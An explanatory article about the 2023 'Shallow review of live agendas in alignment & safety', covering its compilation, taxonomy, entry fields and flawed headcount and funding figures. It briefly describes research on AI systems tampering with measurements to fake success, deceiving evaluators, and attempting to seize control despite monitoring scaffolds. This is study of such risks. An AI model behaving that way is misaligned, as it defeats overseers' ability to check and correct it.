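# The 2023 "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety"

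## What the review is and how it was compiled

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* is an index of AI safety research as of late 2023. Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and a co-author who goes by Stag posted it on 27 November 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety research first appears. It was also posted on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for specialists, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. The review sorts about 55 lines of research into five groups and gives most of them a standard entry.

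Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Much of the work in the review concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. An agenda is a line of research that a person, a team or a loose network pursues with a shared aim. Its entry usually has a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", the steps by which the research should make AI safer. The entry then lists some of the people involved, recent outputs, published critiques, funders, the amount of funding and an estimate of headcount in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE equals one person's full-time work.

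Leech's organisation is Arb Research, a research consultancy. It appears in the 2023 review only in the contact address and the disclosures, whereas *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is presented as an Arb Research project.

Leech and Stag published a short companion, *Appendices to the live agendas*, in the same minute as the main post. It contains earlier surveys of the field, ideas that seemed dead, proposals that draw on biology, organisations that support research but have no agenda of their own, and miscellaneous items. They had cut these lists from the main post for readability. A commenter objected that splitting an index makes it harder to use, and Leech and Stag agreed. The later LessWrong and Alignment Forum versions restore the appendices, while the EA Forum copy still refers readers elsewhere for them.

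### The problem and the earlier maps

Leech and Stag argued that nobody can improve how a field spends its people and money without knowing where they go now, and they judged the existing overviews of the field mostly too old to help. They complained that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", and that people abandoned or renamed ideas without others hearing about it. Leech wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, apart from themes as broad as "ontology identification" (working out how an AI system represents the world).

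The review is deliberately "unreadably long" so that people can search it instead of reading it through, but a search works only if the reader and the review use the same words. Several items in its appendix of dead ideas, headed "Graveyard", are changes of name. Debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge, had become "Critiques and ERO" (ERO stands for externalised reasoning oversight, which means supervising a model through the reasoning it writes out). One reader of the main post was surprised not to find iterated amplification, a well-known scheme for using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, which was listed under the initials IDA. The reply was that people no longer used the name much, and the later LessWrong text spells it out.

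The review is meant for three kinds of user: someone wondering what became of an idea heard at a conference, someone looking for others working on a new insight, and someone who wants a rough headcount. Helping donors choose where to give was a secondary aim. It had been the main aim of the best-known earlier series, in which a forum writer called Larks compared each safety organisation's output over the year with its budget, and its reserves with its budget to see how urgently it needed money. The series ran from 2016 to 2021. In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) announced on 30 August that it would stop, because the work took a great deal of time and Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest.

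The third reason was that small donors had less use for the advice. If Open Philanthropy or FTX, then the big funders, already supported an organisation, a small gift mostly displaced their money. If they had turned it down, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong, and if they had never heard of it, Larks probably could not help either. In a comment on Larks's notice, Nuño Sempere replied that the reviews might now do good by changing the big funders' minds, and that few people investigated the whole field in depth. Leech and Stag refer to "the late Larks reviews" and say donation advice is not the main purpose of their own review, but they suggest four places to give: Manifund, MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Lightspeed Grants.

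Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) came closer to what the review attempts. They spent about 75 hours on a guide to 24 approaches, most of them named after an organisation or a researcher, with a table of each one's problem, method and size. They also gave their opinion of each approach. Larsen, who wrote most of the guide, doubted that Anthropic's interpretability work would scale to AGI and gave mathematical decision theory less than a 10% chance of proving useful for alignment. Leech and Stag instead put most of their opinions in a short editorial, and their entries link to other people's critiques.

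The 2022 guide also shows how quickly such overviews go out of date. Larsen and Lifland listed the research group Redwood under interpretability and adversarial training. By November 2023 the Graveyard included "Redwood interp?", and Redwood's live entries were about testing safety protocols against deliberately misaligned models and about AI systems that tamper with measurements. Externalised reasoning oversight, which was roughly one person's summer project in the 2022 table, had an entry under Anthropic's name a year later.

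Some of the surveys listed in the appendices cover one part of the field, such as interpretability in a 2022 piece by Sharkey and colleagues. Victoria Krakovna's *Paradigms of AI alignment* (2022) covers the whole field and organizes it by concept. It separates the components of an aligned system from the "enablers" that make those components easier to get right. The components are outer alignment (choosing the right training objective) and inner alignment (getting a system that actually pursues it). The enablers include interpretability and the study of bad incentives. The survey is a good way to learn what the problems are, but not how many people work on each or who funds them.

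### Selection, sources and corrections

Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person was recently working on it. He adds that the list is probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. The rule sets no minimum quality or size and doesn't define "recently", so a one-person project on the incentives of AI predictors, with $33,200 in funding, has the same entry format as the fine-tuning of commercial models, which the review estimates at very roughly 1,000 FTEs. The review acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish between massive labs, lone researchers and scattered networks, and suggests using the funding and headcount figures as a rough guide to which is which.

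The review relied on public documents or private correspondence "where possible" for the contents of its entries. Correspondence with the people doing the work can settle things that no website mentions, such as how many of a team are really full-time. But readers often cannot tell which statements come from correspondence and which from a web page, so they cannot check them. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reported using only public information. It explained "shallow" as meaning that the reviewers were not specialists in most of the material and had spent about an hour on each entry.

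A deeper review would have taken much more time. One commenter on the LessWrong post had written opinionated assessments of other people's agendas about three times, and each took roughly 100 hours just to state clearly where the disagreement lay. At that rate, assessing 55 agendas would take 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

Leech and Stag thank 26 people for helpful comments. At least eleven of them also appear in the main entries as people doing the work, including Neel Nanda under mechanistic interpretability (studying a neural network's internal parts to work out the algorithms it has learned), Adam Gleave under the research organisation FAR, and Marius Hobbhahn under Apollo, which tests models for deception. They are well placed to catch a wrong name or an outdated project, but less likely to object to a flattering account of what their own project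 will achieve.

The rest of the checking took place in public. The review asked readers to point out falsehoods, wrongly categorised people and agendas that had been confused with one another, promised edits, and added that "Shouting at us is encouraged". One commenter on LessWrong described a missing agenda: surrounding an untrusted model with filters, classifiers, other models and people so that an attempt to seize control would be more likely to fail or be detected. Leech liked the idea, and it became the entry "Safety scaffolds", with thanks to Zach Stein-Perlman. On the EA Forum, someone from a group that uses causal models to study AI agents supplied a headcount of four to eight and several more papers. The reply was "excellent, thanks, will edit", and the EA Forum entry now gives that headcount.

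So the EA Forum copy is an early version with some corrections. The copies on the other two sites include further edits. Another reader pointed out that the section on altering a model's internals didn't cover editing its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Leech's Alignment Forum text has an entry for this, but the EA Forum text doesn't.

The review also warns that nobody, including its authors, had read all of the material, and that the post "probably still contains >10 inaccurate claims". That is a minimum, and a low one for 55 agendas with half a dozen or more fields each. The EA Forum copy puts this warning and the selection rule near the top, before the entries. The later text puts both after the last entry, where readers who arrive by searching for a name will probably never see them.

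The declared conflicts of interest also changed. In the EA Forum version, Leech counts "one in expectation", because he had applied to the LTFF for a grant for the document. The later LessWrong version omits the application and adds that Lightspeed had given Arb an open-ended grant. In both versions, he says he wrote the document without funding. Both recommend the LTFF and Lightspeed to donors.

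Both versions also say that Leech often works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) and with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into the field. They add that he has worked with Team Shard, which studies how values form inside AI systems, and that CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, once bought him a burrito. The tie to ACS probably matters most, because the group has two entries of its own and technicalities co-wrote the 2022 post announcing it. A group the author knows well is unlikely to fail the "heard of it" test, though neither entry looks inflated.

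### Scope and the "LessWrong bias"

Leech first planned a document about technical alignment alone. People pointed out that this would exclude most current work, including evals (tests of what a trained model can do or tends to do) and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability. Both count as safety research but not, strictly speaking, as alignment research. He therefore widened the plan to technical AGI safety. The text still partly reflects the original plan, since one passage excludes evals meant as groundwork for regulation because "this is a technical alignment post".

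Leech left out governance and advocacy because, he argues, such work naturally gets attention. He admits that this also excludes technical work done for policy, such as forecasting, monitoring computing power, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy). He also left out secret research and did not look for the "notable amount" of relevant work by ordinary labs and academics who don't describe it as alignment.

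This last omission drew the most serious objection to the scope. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that cooperation, one of the review's topics, is a mature academic subject with researchers in many countries, and that picking out a few projects familiar to LessWrong readers was "just reinforcing the bubble". The commenter said the same "LessWrong bias" explained the absence of work on the social institutions that would have to cope with a superintelligent AI. A purely technical example of missing work was the US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had already funded 16 projects by university teams at $250,000 to $800,000 each. The total was between $4 million and $12.8 million, far more than many agendas in the review had.

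Leech accepted one suggestion and added a line on cooperation research. He declined to include work on institutions because the post was "already unmanageable" without policy and political economy, but said this choice of scope should not be taken as indifference. He said the charge of bias against social questions had been "perfectly true last year, but no longer". Sharon Li was the only one of the NSF researchers who seemed to him to be doing work relevant to AGI, though he was happy to be corrected.

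The commenter tried to correct him. People dispute whether there is a sharp line between safety for AGI and safety for present systems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for one, does not draw one. Judging by the abstracts, most of the 16 projects looked potentially relevant. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the programme and its staff helped evaluate the projects, so it was unlikely to have backed many that had no bearing on AGI.

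Leech was relying on a quick look and the commenter on abstracts. The point about Open Philanthropy has some merit, because the review also lists it as a funder of Redwood, Apollo and CHAI, although a joint programme has to satisfy the NSF's aims too. The commenter's case is much stronger on the selection rule. Leech calls his two-part test the only criterion, and the 16 projects passed it, because he had heard of them once someone showed them to him and funded teams were presumably working on them. He excluded them by also judging their relevance to AGI, which the rule does not mention. That is a reasonable test for an index of AGI safety, but it makes the review a poor guide to how much safety research universities were doing in 2023. In his last comment in the thread, Leech said he would consider a second review post if a funder paid for it.

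## How the review sorts the agendas

Gavin Leech and Stag sort the agendas into five groups, but the summary at the top of the review lists only four. The fifth is for organisations that pursue several lines of work. In the table below, an entry is any heading with at least a one-sentence summary, excluding those in the appendices.

| Group | Subgroups | Entries, later LessWrong text | Entries, EA Forum text |
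|---|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Evals; interpretability; understanding learning | 11 | 12 |
| Control the thing | Preventing deception; surgical model edits; getting it to learn what we want; goal robustness | 14 | 13 |
| Make AI solve it | Scalable oversight, including task decomposition and adversarial methods | 6 | 6 |
| Theory | End-to-end solutions; agency; corrigibility; ontology identification; cooperation | 18 | 18 |
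| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | None | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 55 | 55 |

The totals match by coincidence, because the later text adds an entry for weight editing but moves Victor Levoso's one-person interpretability project into a list of other efforts. The counts are a poor guide to how many people work in each area. Theory has a third of the entries, but many of them cover only one to five people.

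### The five groups

"Understand existing models" covers research on already-trained models. Evals test how a model behaves, interpretability studies what it computes, and the "understand learning" subgroup covers how training produced the result. Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to automatically find all of a model's circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out a piece of an algorithm. Researchers could then see whether the model was going to do something bad, and edit or delete it. Concept-based interpretability is a fallback in case this proves too hard, and looks for a model's goals at a higher level without reconstructing all the lower-level details.

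The research group Timaeus studies the learning process. Its researchers look for phase transitions, points in training at which a network's structure changes abruptly. They expect these changes to leave traces that help locate the new structure. They want to catch deceptive tendencies early because intervening after training may be hopeless.

"Control the thing" covers agendas for affecting a model's behaviour predictably. One entry on preventing deception concerns measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a failed task look like a success. Redwood's researchers want to detect this and then build models that don't do it. Mild optimisation, listed under goal robustness, is a response to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. If nobody can specify a superintelligent system's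 goal exactly, a system that settles for "good enough" may do far less damage than one that maximises.

The six agendas in "Make AI solve it" use models to help with alignment, and they differ in how much of the work they would hand over to the models. OpenAI's Superalignment team was preparing to align an automated researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help with the rest of the problem. Supporters of cyborgism want researchers to think with the help of language models instead of outsourcing the work to autonomous agents.

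"Theory" means working out what the field needs to know, and then finding it out. Leech and Stag remark that this used to be all anyone could do. The first plans in this group are called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions", a half-mocking name for elaborate plans to solve the whole problem. In one, the Open Agency Architecture, AI helps to build a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand. People express preferences about future states, and a formal proof has to show that the AI's behaviour satisfies them, at least in broad terms.

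In the narrower natural abstractions agenda, John Wentworth is testing whether the world is structured so that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts. If it is, researchers can worry less about whether an AGI will learn human concepts such as love. Eight of the 18 theory entries concern agency (what an agent is and how one behaves), and only one concerns corrigibility (an AI system's acceptance of correction or shutdown).

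The last group is for organisations making many bets, which Leech and Stag admit are "awkward for a topic taxonomy". It contains Apollo, FAR, David Krueger's lab, the AI Objectives Institute, DeepMind's alignment team and several teams at Anthropic. FAR's stated aim, for example, is a science of robustness, but it also publishes many interpretability papers.

### One agenda in several places

The review uses a different criterion for different groups. Understanding and control are aims, "Make AI solve it" is a means that could serve either aim, theory is a kind of work, and the fifth group is defined by who does the research. The other four groups are also partly organised by who does the research, since 16 of their 49 entries have an organisation's name in the title. DeepMind's work therefore appears in at least four groups. A text search will find most of it, but someone who reads only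 the DeepMind entry in the last group will miss a good deal.

An agenda's ambition can also affect where it is placed. A commenter on Leech's EA Forum post asked where he would put a project to design a new kind of agent, with a Bayesian network as its model of the world and a planner that works towards aspirations. Leech suggested end-to-end solutions, "getting it to learn what we want" or task decomposition, depending on how ambitious the project was. He said he had put the Open Agency Architecture among the end-to-end solutions because it was ambitious, but that it could go in various places.

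Leech and Stag say their index maps work to conceptual clusters "1-1". Activation engineering is the clearest exception, because it serves two purposes. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers look for a pattern in them that goes with some trait, such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. If the output changes as expected, they have causal evidence that the pattern matters and a way to steer the model.

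The review lists activation engineering under both interpretability and control. Under interpretability, researchers can use these interventions to test theories of how a model works. The "unsupervised" versions do so without human labels, which may help researchers find representations that no one would have thought to label. Under control, the review presents activation engineering as a way to steer models and another layer of defence on top of fine-tuning, which is hard to pre-empt because it acts so close to the output. Even in that entry, Leech and Stag call it at least as much an approach to interpretability as to control.

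The review lists activation engineering twice, and there is a good case for this because the agenda has two theories of change. One commenter on Leech's LessWrong post thought a taxonomy had to follow either methods or theories of change, and preferred theories of change, with the same work appearing in several places where necessary. But the two entries list the same outputs, so readers cannot tell which papers serve which purpose, and anyone adding up the headcounts will probably count some people twice.

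The label on the interpretability entry was also going out of date. Another commenter pointed out that much of the work was now supervised and suggested merging the entry with model edits next time.

This work also appears in a third place, under shard theory, which models an agent as an ensemble of competing influences. Shard theory is in the theory group, but Leech and Stag describe its 2023 output as solid empirical work on control and interpretability, and refer readers to activation engineering. All three entries name Alex Turner. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept "Control the thing", but the 2025 edition combines understanding and control in a group headed *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*.

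Comments on the 2023 review filled some gaps but did not make the boundaries between categories any clearer. Weight editing and safety scaffolds were both added to the control category, although the theory of change for weight editing begins by describing it as "the other half of mech interp". A third change followed a researcher's complaint that the description of brain-based work in *Appendices to the live agendas* bore no resemblance to their own. Leech promised a section in the main post, which now has an entry on "Social-instinct AGI". This agenda aims to work out how the brain produces social and moral instincts and perhaps adapt some of them for AI.

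### The Graveyard

Only some of the 21 items in the Graveyard are there because they were renamed. Impact measures, which would penalise an AI system for its side effects, had become "power aversion". Market-making and logical inductors appear with no explanation and are presumably no longer pursued. Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, is there because it had succeeded. Almost every language model fitted the description by then, so it was no longer a separate agenda. Six items have question marks.

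Iterated amplification is one of the Graveyard items with an arrow to its successors. In it, several copies of a weak but aligned AI system work together on a task too hard for one copy. Developers train a new system to produce the group's answers by itself, then repeat the process with copies of the new system. The listed successors are critiques, in which models find faults in answers, and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to judge the outputs that train the next system. The review describes recursive reward modelling as "supposedly not dead" but one of the tools Superalignment will build.

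A commenter on LessWrong disputed that either iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling turned into the other, and argued that they are rival answers to the same problem. In the commenter's view, iterated amplification needs no human in the loop once there is a weak aligned system to start from, whereas recursive reward modelling keeps a human judge throughout. DeepMind's original post on recursive reward modelling had also listed amplification as a separate direction.

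Research on debate continued under that name in 2023, although the Graveyard lists it as renamed. The later LessWrong text describes the joint work of Anthropic and a New York University group as "debate 2.0" and lists a paper from it with "Debate" in the title. The outputs of DeepMind's alignment team also include a debate paper. The Graveyard is therefore a poor guide to whether work on an idea had stopped, and is more useful as a list of old names to search for.

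Leech also misjudged an agenda outside the Graveyard, doubting that anyone was still doing much manual reverse engineering of models. A former trainee of Neel Nanda's replied that three of the four outputs from that year's trainees were this kind of work. Leech agreed, and the later text describes the agenda as "alive and well".

### Scalable oversight and "prosaic" alignment

The commenter who objected to the treatment of amplification also objected more broadly to how the review classified scalable oversight. Leech and Stag define scalable oversight as helping humans supervise models and say it is hard to separate cleanly from ambitious mechanistic interpretability. The commenter replied that people in the industry use the term more specifically, to mean how to give a very capable model a good training signal. A 2022 Anthropic paper described supervision that stays reliable once models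 reach roughly human-level performance, and cited a 2016 paper that had framed the problem in much the same way. The commenter argued that scalable oversight belonged under "Control the thing" because both papers were about what to optimise a model for, not about one AI system inspecting the internals of another.

The commenter was right about the usual meaning, which matches at least one later classification. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoc at CHAI, puts scalable oversight directly after value learning and specification, the work of teaching models the right objectives. But the usual meaning doesn't settle which group is correct, because one group is defined by its aim and the other by its method. Recursive reward modelling aims to control a model and uses AI to do it, so it fits both.

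In the EA Forum version, Superalignment, cyborgism and a project on AI systems that improve other AI systems come before the scalable oversight heading. The later LessWrong text makes the problem worse by putting all six entries of the group under that heading. Cyborgism is a way for people to do research with language models, and it is hard to see how that counts as supervising the models.

The commenter made a similar point about "prosaic alignment". Paul Christiano had coined the term for aligning AI built with methods much like current ones. In his usage, "prosaic" describes the AI, so any technique for aligning deep neural networks qualifies, however unusual. Leech and Stag use the term for adjusting a model by optimising its output, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In the original sense, most of the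 control group and much of the interpretability work would be prosaic alignment too.

Leech preferred the name "blind output alignment" but kept "prosaic alignment" because it was well established. However, the established term had a different meaning, which is a serious drawback in an index that people are supposed to search by name. "Blind output alignment" would at least have described what the entry covers.

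Neither placement changed. Leech and Stag had already acknowledged that their categories overlap substantially, and Leech warned readers that they were "unlikely to like my partition into subfields" and linked to alternatives. The warning is fair for scalable oversight, which could reasonably go in several categories, but it doesn't excuse giving an established term a second meaning.

### A rival grid

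Another commenter proposed replacing the list with a grid of five levels of system (a single AI system, a human working with an AI, a group of AI systems, a large society of humans and AIs, and an AI lab) and four stages in a system's life (design, training, operation and long-term evolution). The commenter thought almost all of the 20 cells were interesting and some were badly neglected. An earlier version by Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, had six levels and 24 cells.

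Cognitive emulation, an agenda of the company Conjecture, shows how the two schemes differ. Conjecture wants to build AI that reasons in partly human ways, on the theory that a system with human-like heuristics will not go to extremes. The review lists it under end-to-end solutions, next to plans for provably safe systems, so readers can see that it is meant as a complete strategy and which strategies it competes with.

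The grid places cognitive emulation under groups of AI systems, alongside debate. This shows a similarity the review misses, since both agendas depend on how several AI components work together. The grid also shows when the work has to happen, which would be the design stage because cognitive emulation restricts what developers build. But it doesn't show how much of the alignment problem cognitive emulation is supposed to solve.

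The grid can also show gaps, which a list of existing agendas cannot. Its column for long-term evolution includes economic incentives and AI's effects on society, most of which Leech had ruled out of scope. The grid is much less useful where the field is crowded. For a single AI system, RLHF, mechanistic interpretability and evals all share the training cell. Leventov's earlier version also puts scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability in one cell, so it cannot show the distinction that the critic of the review's scalable oversight heading wanted to draw. Activation engineering would still be hard to place, since the commenter lists the closely related "representations engineering" under training, while steering acts on a model in operation.

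## What each entry records and how reliable it is

A full entry in the review has nine fields, including a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, a line for judging the organisation and a line for resources, usually money. Gavin Leech and Stag filled in far more fields for some agendas than for others. Of the 55 entries in Leech's later text, 40 give a headcount and only 25 give a sum of money.

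### What the fields contain

Some summaries and theories of change quote the researchers, while others are Leech and Stag's own wording. A theory of change in the review may even be one that the people doing the work have never put forward. For prosaic alignment, Leech and Stag had to supply the theory themselves. They labelled it a "steelman" (the best case they could make for someone else's position) and listed its "imputed assumptions", including that progress is generally smooth. In the EA Forum text, Leech adds that he hasn't seen any of the companies named there state this theory. The later text omits that remark and links to a related view by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope.

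Some theories of change barely explain how the work would help. The one for a project on defining disempowerment mathematically is "formalisms will be useful in the future". The one for reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback, is longer but may leave out the main aim. The plan it gives is to find out what goes wrong when people help train a model, then build tools that make their wishes easier to learn. A commenter on Leech's LessWrong post doubted that this was what supporters hope for, which is a system that stays uncertain about people's preferences and asks when it is unsure. This is a serious omission, because the uncertainty gives the system a reason to seek guidance in unfamiliar situations. The entry's wording didn't change after the comment.

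Entries name people only to help readers find their way. A request to list more members of a New York University group got the reply that being named "isn't meant as an honorific", and the names were added. The entry on mild optimisation gives an estimate of two people but no names. The entry on the "sharp left turn", a feared point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment, names three people "in the past" and lists a postmortem as its output for 2023. This makes it a doubtful case for an index of live agendas, although it still has an estimate of two full-time equivalents.

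The output lists mix papers with blog posts, drafts and sometimes other groups' work, so their length is a poor measure of productivity. The entry on OpenAI's Superalignment team lists seven critiques, while about 20 entries list none. Apollo's is the only entry where Leech and Stag state that there are "No public critiques yet". A blank elsewhere could mean that nobody had criticised the work or that Leech and Stag hadn't found the criticism. Small, new agendas probably attract little criticism however weak they are. FOCAL, a research group on game theory for AI, sent in its own critique, saying that its theory of change is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

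### The five unscored criteria

All but two entries have the line "Trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good, alignment mindset: ?". The terms come from *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2017 an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he answered with a list of requirements and described several levels of performance on each.

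| Criterion | What a project needs | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Trustworthy people have legal and practical control of the project's work, including any running AGI | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | The project can keep its research from being released by default | Everyone agrees to this, and people see only what they need to know |
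| Opsec (operational security) | Outsiders such as intelligence agencies cannot get hold of the code | Major governments cannot steal it unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good | The project has a credible commitment to people's welfare now and to a good long-term future | Its long-run goal is something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and it is humble about its own ideas in the meantime |
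| Alignment mindset | Someone with technical control can invent new alignment measures, and everyone expects the problem to be very hard | That person is technical lead and can overrule anyone in the organisation |

The sixth dimension, resources, has its own field in the review. Leech says he includes the other five without scoring them "to remind you that we often know little about each other", and that he doesn't mean to criticize anyone.

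There are good reasons not to score Yudkowsky's criteria. Outsiders can rarely tell how secure an organisation's servers are or who could overrule its safety staff. Yudkowsky also thought that people with only ordinary caution might be unable to recognise a real alignment mindset in others. And he was describing projects that build AGI, which most of the agendas in the review are not. Command hardly applies to a single researcher working on a theory of abstraction. Closure conflicts with the outputs field, since a group that publishes nothing would do well on closure and have no outputs to list.

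But if nobody can fill in the line, there is little reason to print it more than 50 times. It gives no information about any particular agenda, and someone who finds one entry by searching could easily think the question mark means that Leech and Stag investigated that group and couldn't decide.

### Three entries compared

The entries for Timaeus, Superalignment and ARC Theory show how much the entries differ. Timaeus was a new research organisation working on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training. ARC Theory is the Alignment Research Center's theory team.

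| Field | Timaeus | Superalignment | ARC Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find and interpret abrupt changes during training | Be ready to align an automated researcher of roughly human ability | Train an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it has reason to hide it |
| Names | Four | Four | Two |
| FTEs | 10 | 30? | No line |
| Outputs in 2023 | Two pieces of research, and a pointer to another group's models | One link, marked "whole org" | "Nothing public" |
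| Critiques | Three, one of them its own | Seven | Two links, marked "clarification" and "alternative formulation" |
| Funders | Manifund | Microsoft | ? |
| Resources | $145,000 | About $100 million of compute | ? |

The Timaeus entry looks like one of the more reliable, because every field except the unscored line is filled in and neither number has a question mark. Its funding came through Manifund, a website where people post projects and ask for money. In its proposal there, the team asked for support for six months of work to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They planned to look for abrupt changes in several kinds of model, using measures such as the training loss, and work out what the network was computing at each change. They would then compare the results with structures other researchers had found in fully trained models.

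This is only the first step in the theory of change, followed by automated interpretability and catching deceptive tendencies before training ends. Someone who read only the entry could easily think Timaeus was already working on deception. The proposal promised papers and a clear idea of whether the approach "has legs".

The figures of 10 people and $145,000 also don't fit together. The money would pay 10 people $14,500 each, or $29,000 a year if it had to last six months. The proposal named a core team of four and a shortlist of researchers to hire. About four months after its launch in late October 2023, Timaeus counted six people and said it worked closely with the research group of Daniel Murfet, a member of the core team. It also reported paying well below standard rates for AI safety research, but low pay probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The figure of 10 more likely includes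 collaborators whom the grant didn't pay.

The entry also leaves out forthcoming grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants, largely with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in its list for the second half of the year, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn funded. Together these are over three times the sum in the entry. Leech and Stag may not have been able to see them, because SFF kept adding grants to the list after first publishing it.

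Superalignment's $100 million is an estimate of what 20% of OpenAI's secured compute "alone" was worth, so it excludes salaries. Dividing it by 30 people gives over $3 million each, more than 200 times the figure for Timaeus. But this compares a company's computers with a small grant, so it is very weak evidence of how well either group could pay its researchers.

The ARC Theory entry is missing figures for headcount and funding, which doesn't mean the team was small or poorly funded. Judging by their labels, the two links listed under critiques may not be criticisms. The entry is mainly useful for understanding the agenda's aim and finding the people involved.

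### Adding up the headcounts

Sixteen of the 18 theory entries give a headcount, and these total 67 to 71 FTEs. The estimate for ambitious mechanistic interpretability is 80, followed by a question mark, and the estimate for prosaic alignment is very roughly 1,000.

By the review's figures, about fourteen times as many people worked on prosaic alignment as on theory. If the figure for prosaic alignment were three times too high, the ratio would still be nearly five to one, so it is safe to conclude that far more people were adjusting models than working on the theories in the review. But many of the people adjusting models were presumably improving commercial products, and Leech and Stag call prosaic alignment "Not really an agenda, but part of agendas". The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how the field divided the effort it intended for safety.

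The gap between theory and mechanistic interpretability is too small to be meaningful. ARC Theory and the agenda on understanding optimisation have no headcounts, and the gap would disappear if they had 9 to 13 FTEs between them. By these figures, theory as a whole was about the size of one large interpretability agenda, and it was very fragmented. The Center on Long-Term Risk (15), Conjecture (11, with a question mark) and FOCAL (7) account for about half the total, and the other 13 entries average fewer than three people. Whether theory needed more people depends on what another person could have achieved there, which headcounts don't measure.

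Adding all the estimates except the one for prosaic alignment gives about 500 FTEs, but this is not a count of the field because entries overlap. The 80 people in mechanistic interpretability explicitly include staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and Apollo, whose own entries add another 60, 40 and 14. Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey each appear under both mechanistic interpretability and their own organisation. The Alignment of Complex Systems group has two entries of four FTEs each, and both name Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak. The two entries on activation engineering have about 15 and 20 FTEs and share some names. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood appears in three entries.

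The total also leaves people out, because twelve entries have only a question mark for headcount and three have no headcount line. These entries include red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), reward learning and DeepMind's scalable alignment work. Nobody can tell from the review whether the missing people outnumber those it counts twice.

Even the individual estimates are imprecise. Fifteen of the 40 have a question mark, and Leech and Stag don't explain how that differs from the one or two tildes they use to mark approximate numbers. The estimate of four to eight people for the causal-models agenda came from a member of the group, who explained on Leech's EA Forum post that the number depended on how one counted fractions of various PhD students' time. If a group member could only narrow the number to within a factor of two, an outsider's estimate of exactly four people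 for another agenda doesn't deserve much confidence.

### Why the money cannot be added up

The resources field mixes grants, annual income, computing power and money that organisations only expected to receive. The entry for the Open Agency Architecture lists "very roughly" £50 million and about five FTEs. The funders include the British state and another organisation's "future funder", so much of the money had probably not yet arrived.

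Some of the dollar figures cover a whole organisation that does many other things. The entry on indirect ways of detecting deception gives $10,618,729 for the whole Center for AI Safety, and the entry on reward learning gives $12,222,246 for all of CHAI, a figure from 2021. Leech and Stag label both clearly, but neither figure shows what the agenda itself cost in 2023.

The figure for Redwood has more problems. Both of Redwood's entries list $5,300,000, described as the whole organisation's figure for "last year", so anyone adding up the entries would count it twice. It also exactly matches a general-support grant that Open Philanthropy lists under 2023. Open Philanthropy's previous general-support grant was $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a further $1,098,000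 for Redwood. Leech and Stag seem to have mistaken one funder's grant for Redwood's annual budget.

Public records could have filled some of the gaps in the funders field. The entry for FAR has a question mark there, although SFF had recommended two grants to it, totaling $3,091,000, in the first half of 2023. That is about twice FAR's 2022 income, which the entry gives as its resources. The entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists two funders, each with a question mark, but omits SFF, which had recommended $1,327,000 for it in the same round.

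The plus sign in a funding figure can also stand for a large sum. The entry for QACI, a proposal for giving an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics, lists "$438,000+". This matches the first Lightspeed payment to Orthogonal, the organisation behind the proposal. According to the notes to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, Orthogonal was also due a separate grant of $275,000, which would bring the total to $713,000.

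### Errors and their causes

The most complicated error came from a funder's list. Victor Levoso was studying whether a Google model had really learned to do reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) within a single run. The EA Forum entry lists $86,000 from Lightspeed for his project. On LessWrong, the applicant objected that the post listed "68k" for the project, when Lightspeed had written to turn it down and it had received nothing. Stag had taken the grant from SFF's published recommendations, which also list $86,000, so "68k" was probably a slip.

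According to a second-hand explanation in the LessWrong thread, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had published the Lightspeed grants too early, and Lightspeed was still catching up. SFF's table also shows $0 for Levoso in the first of two rounds of payments, which should have been a warning that no money had arrived. The applicant later reported that Lightspeed had approved a grant because Tallinn had increased his funding, although the amount could still change. The figure in the EA Forum copy may therefore have turned out to be right.

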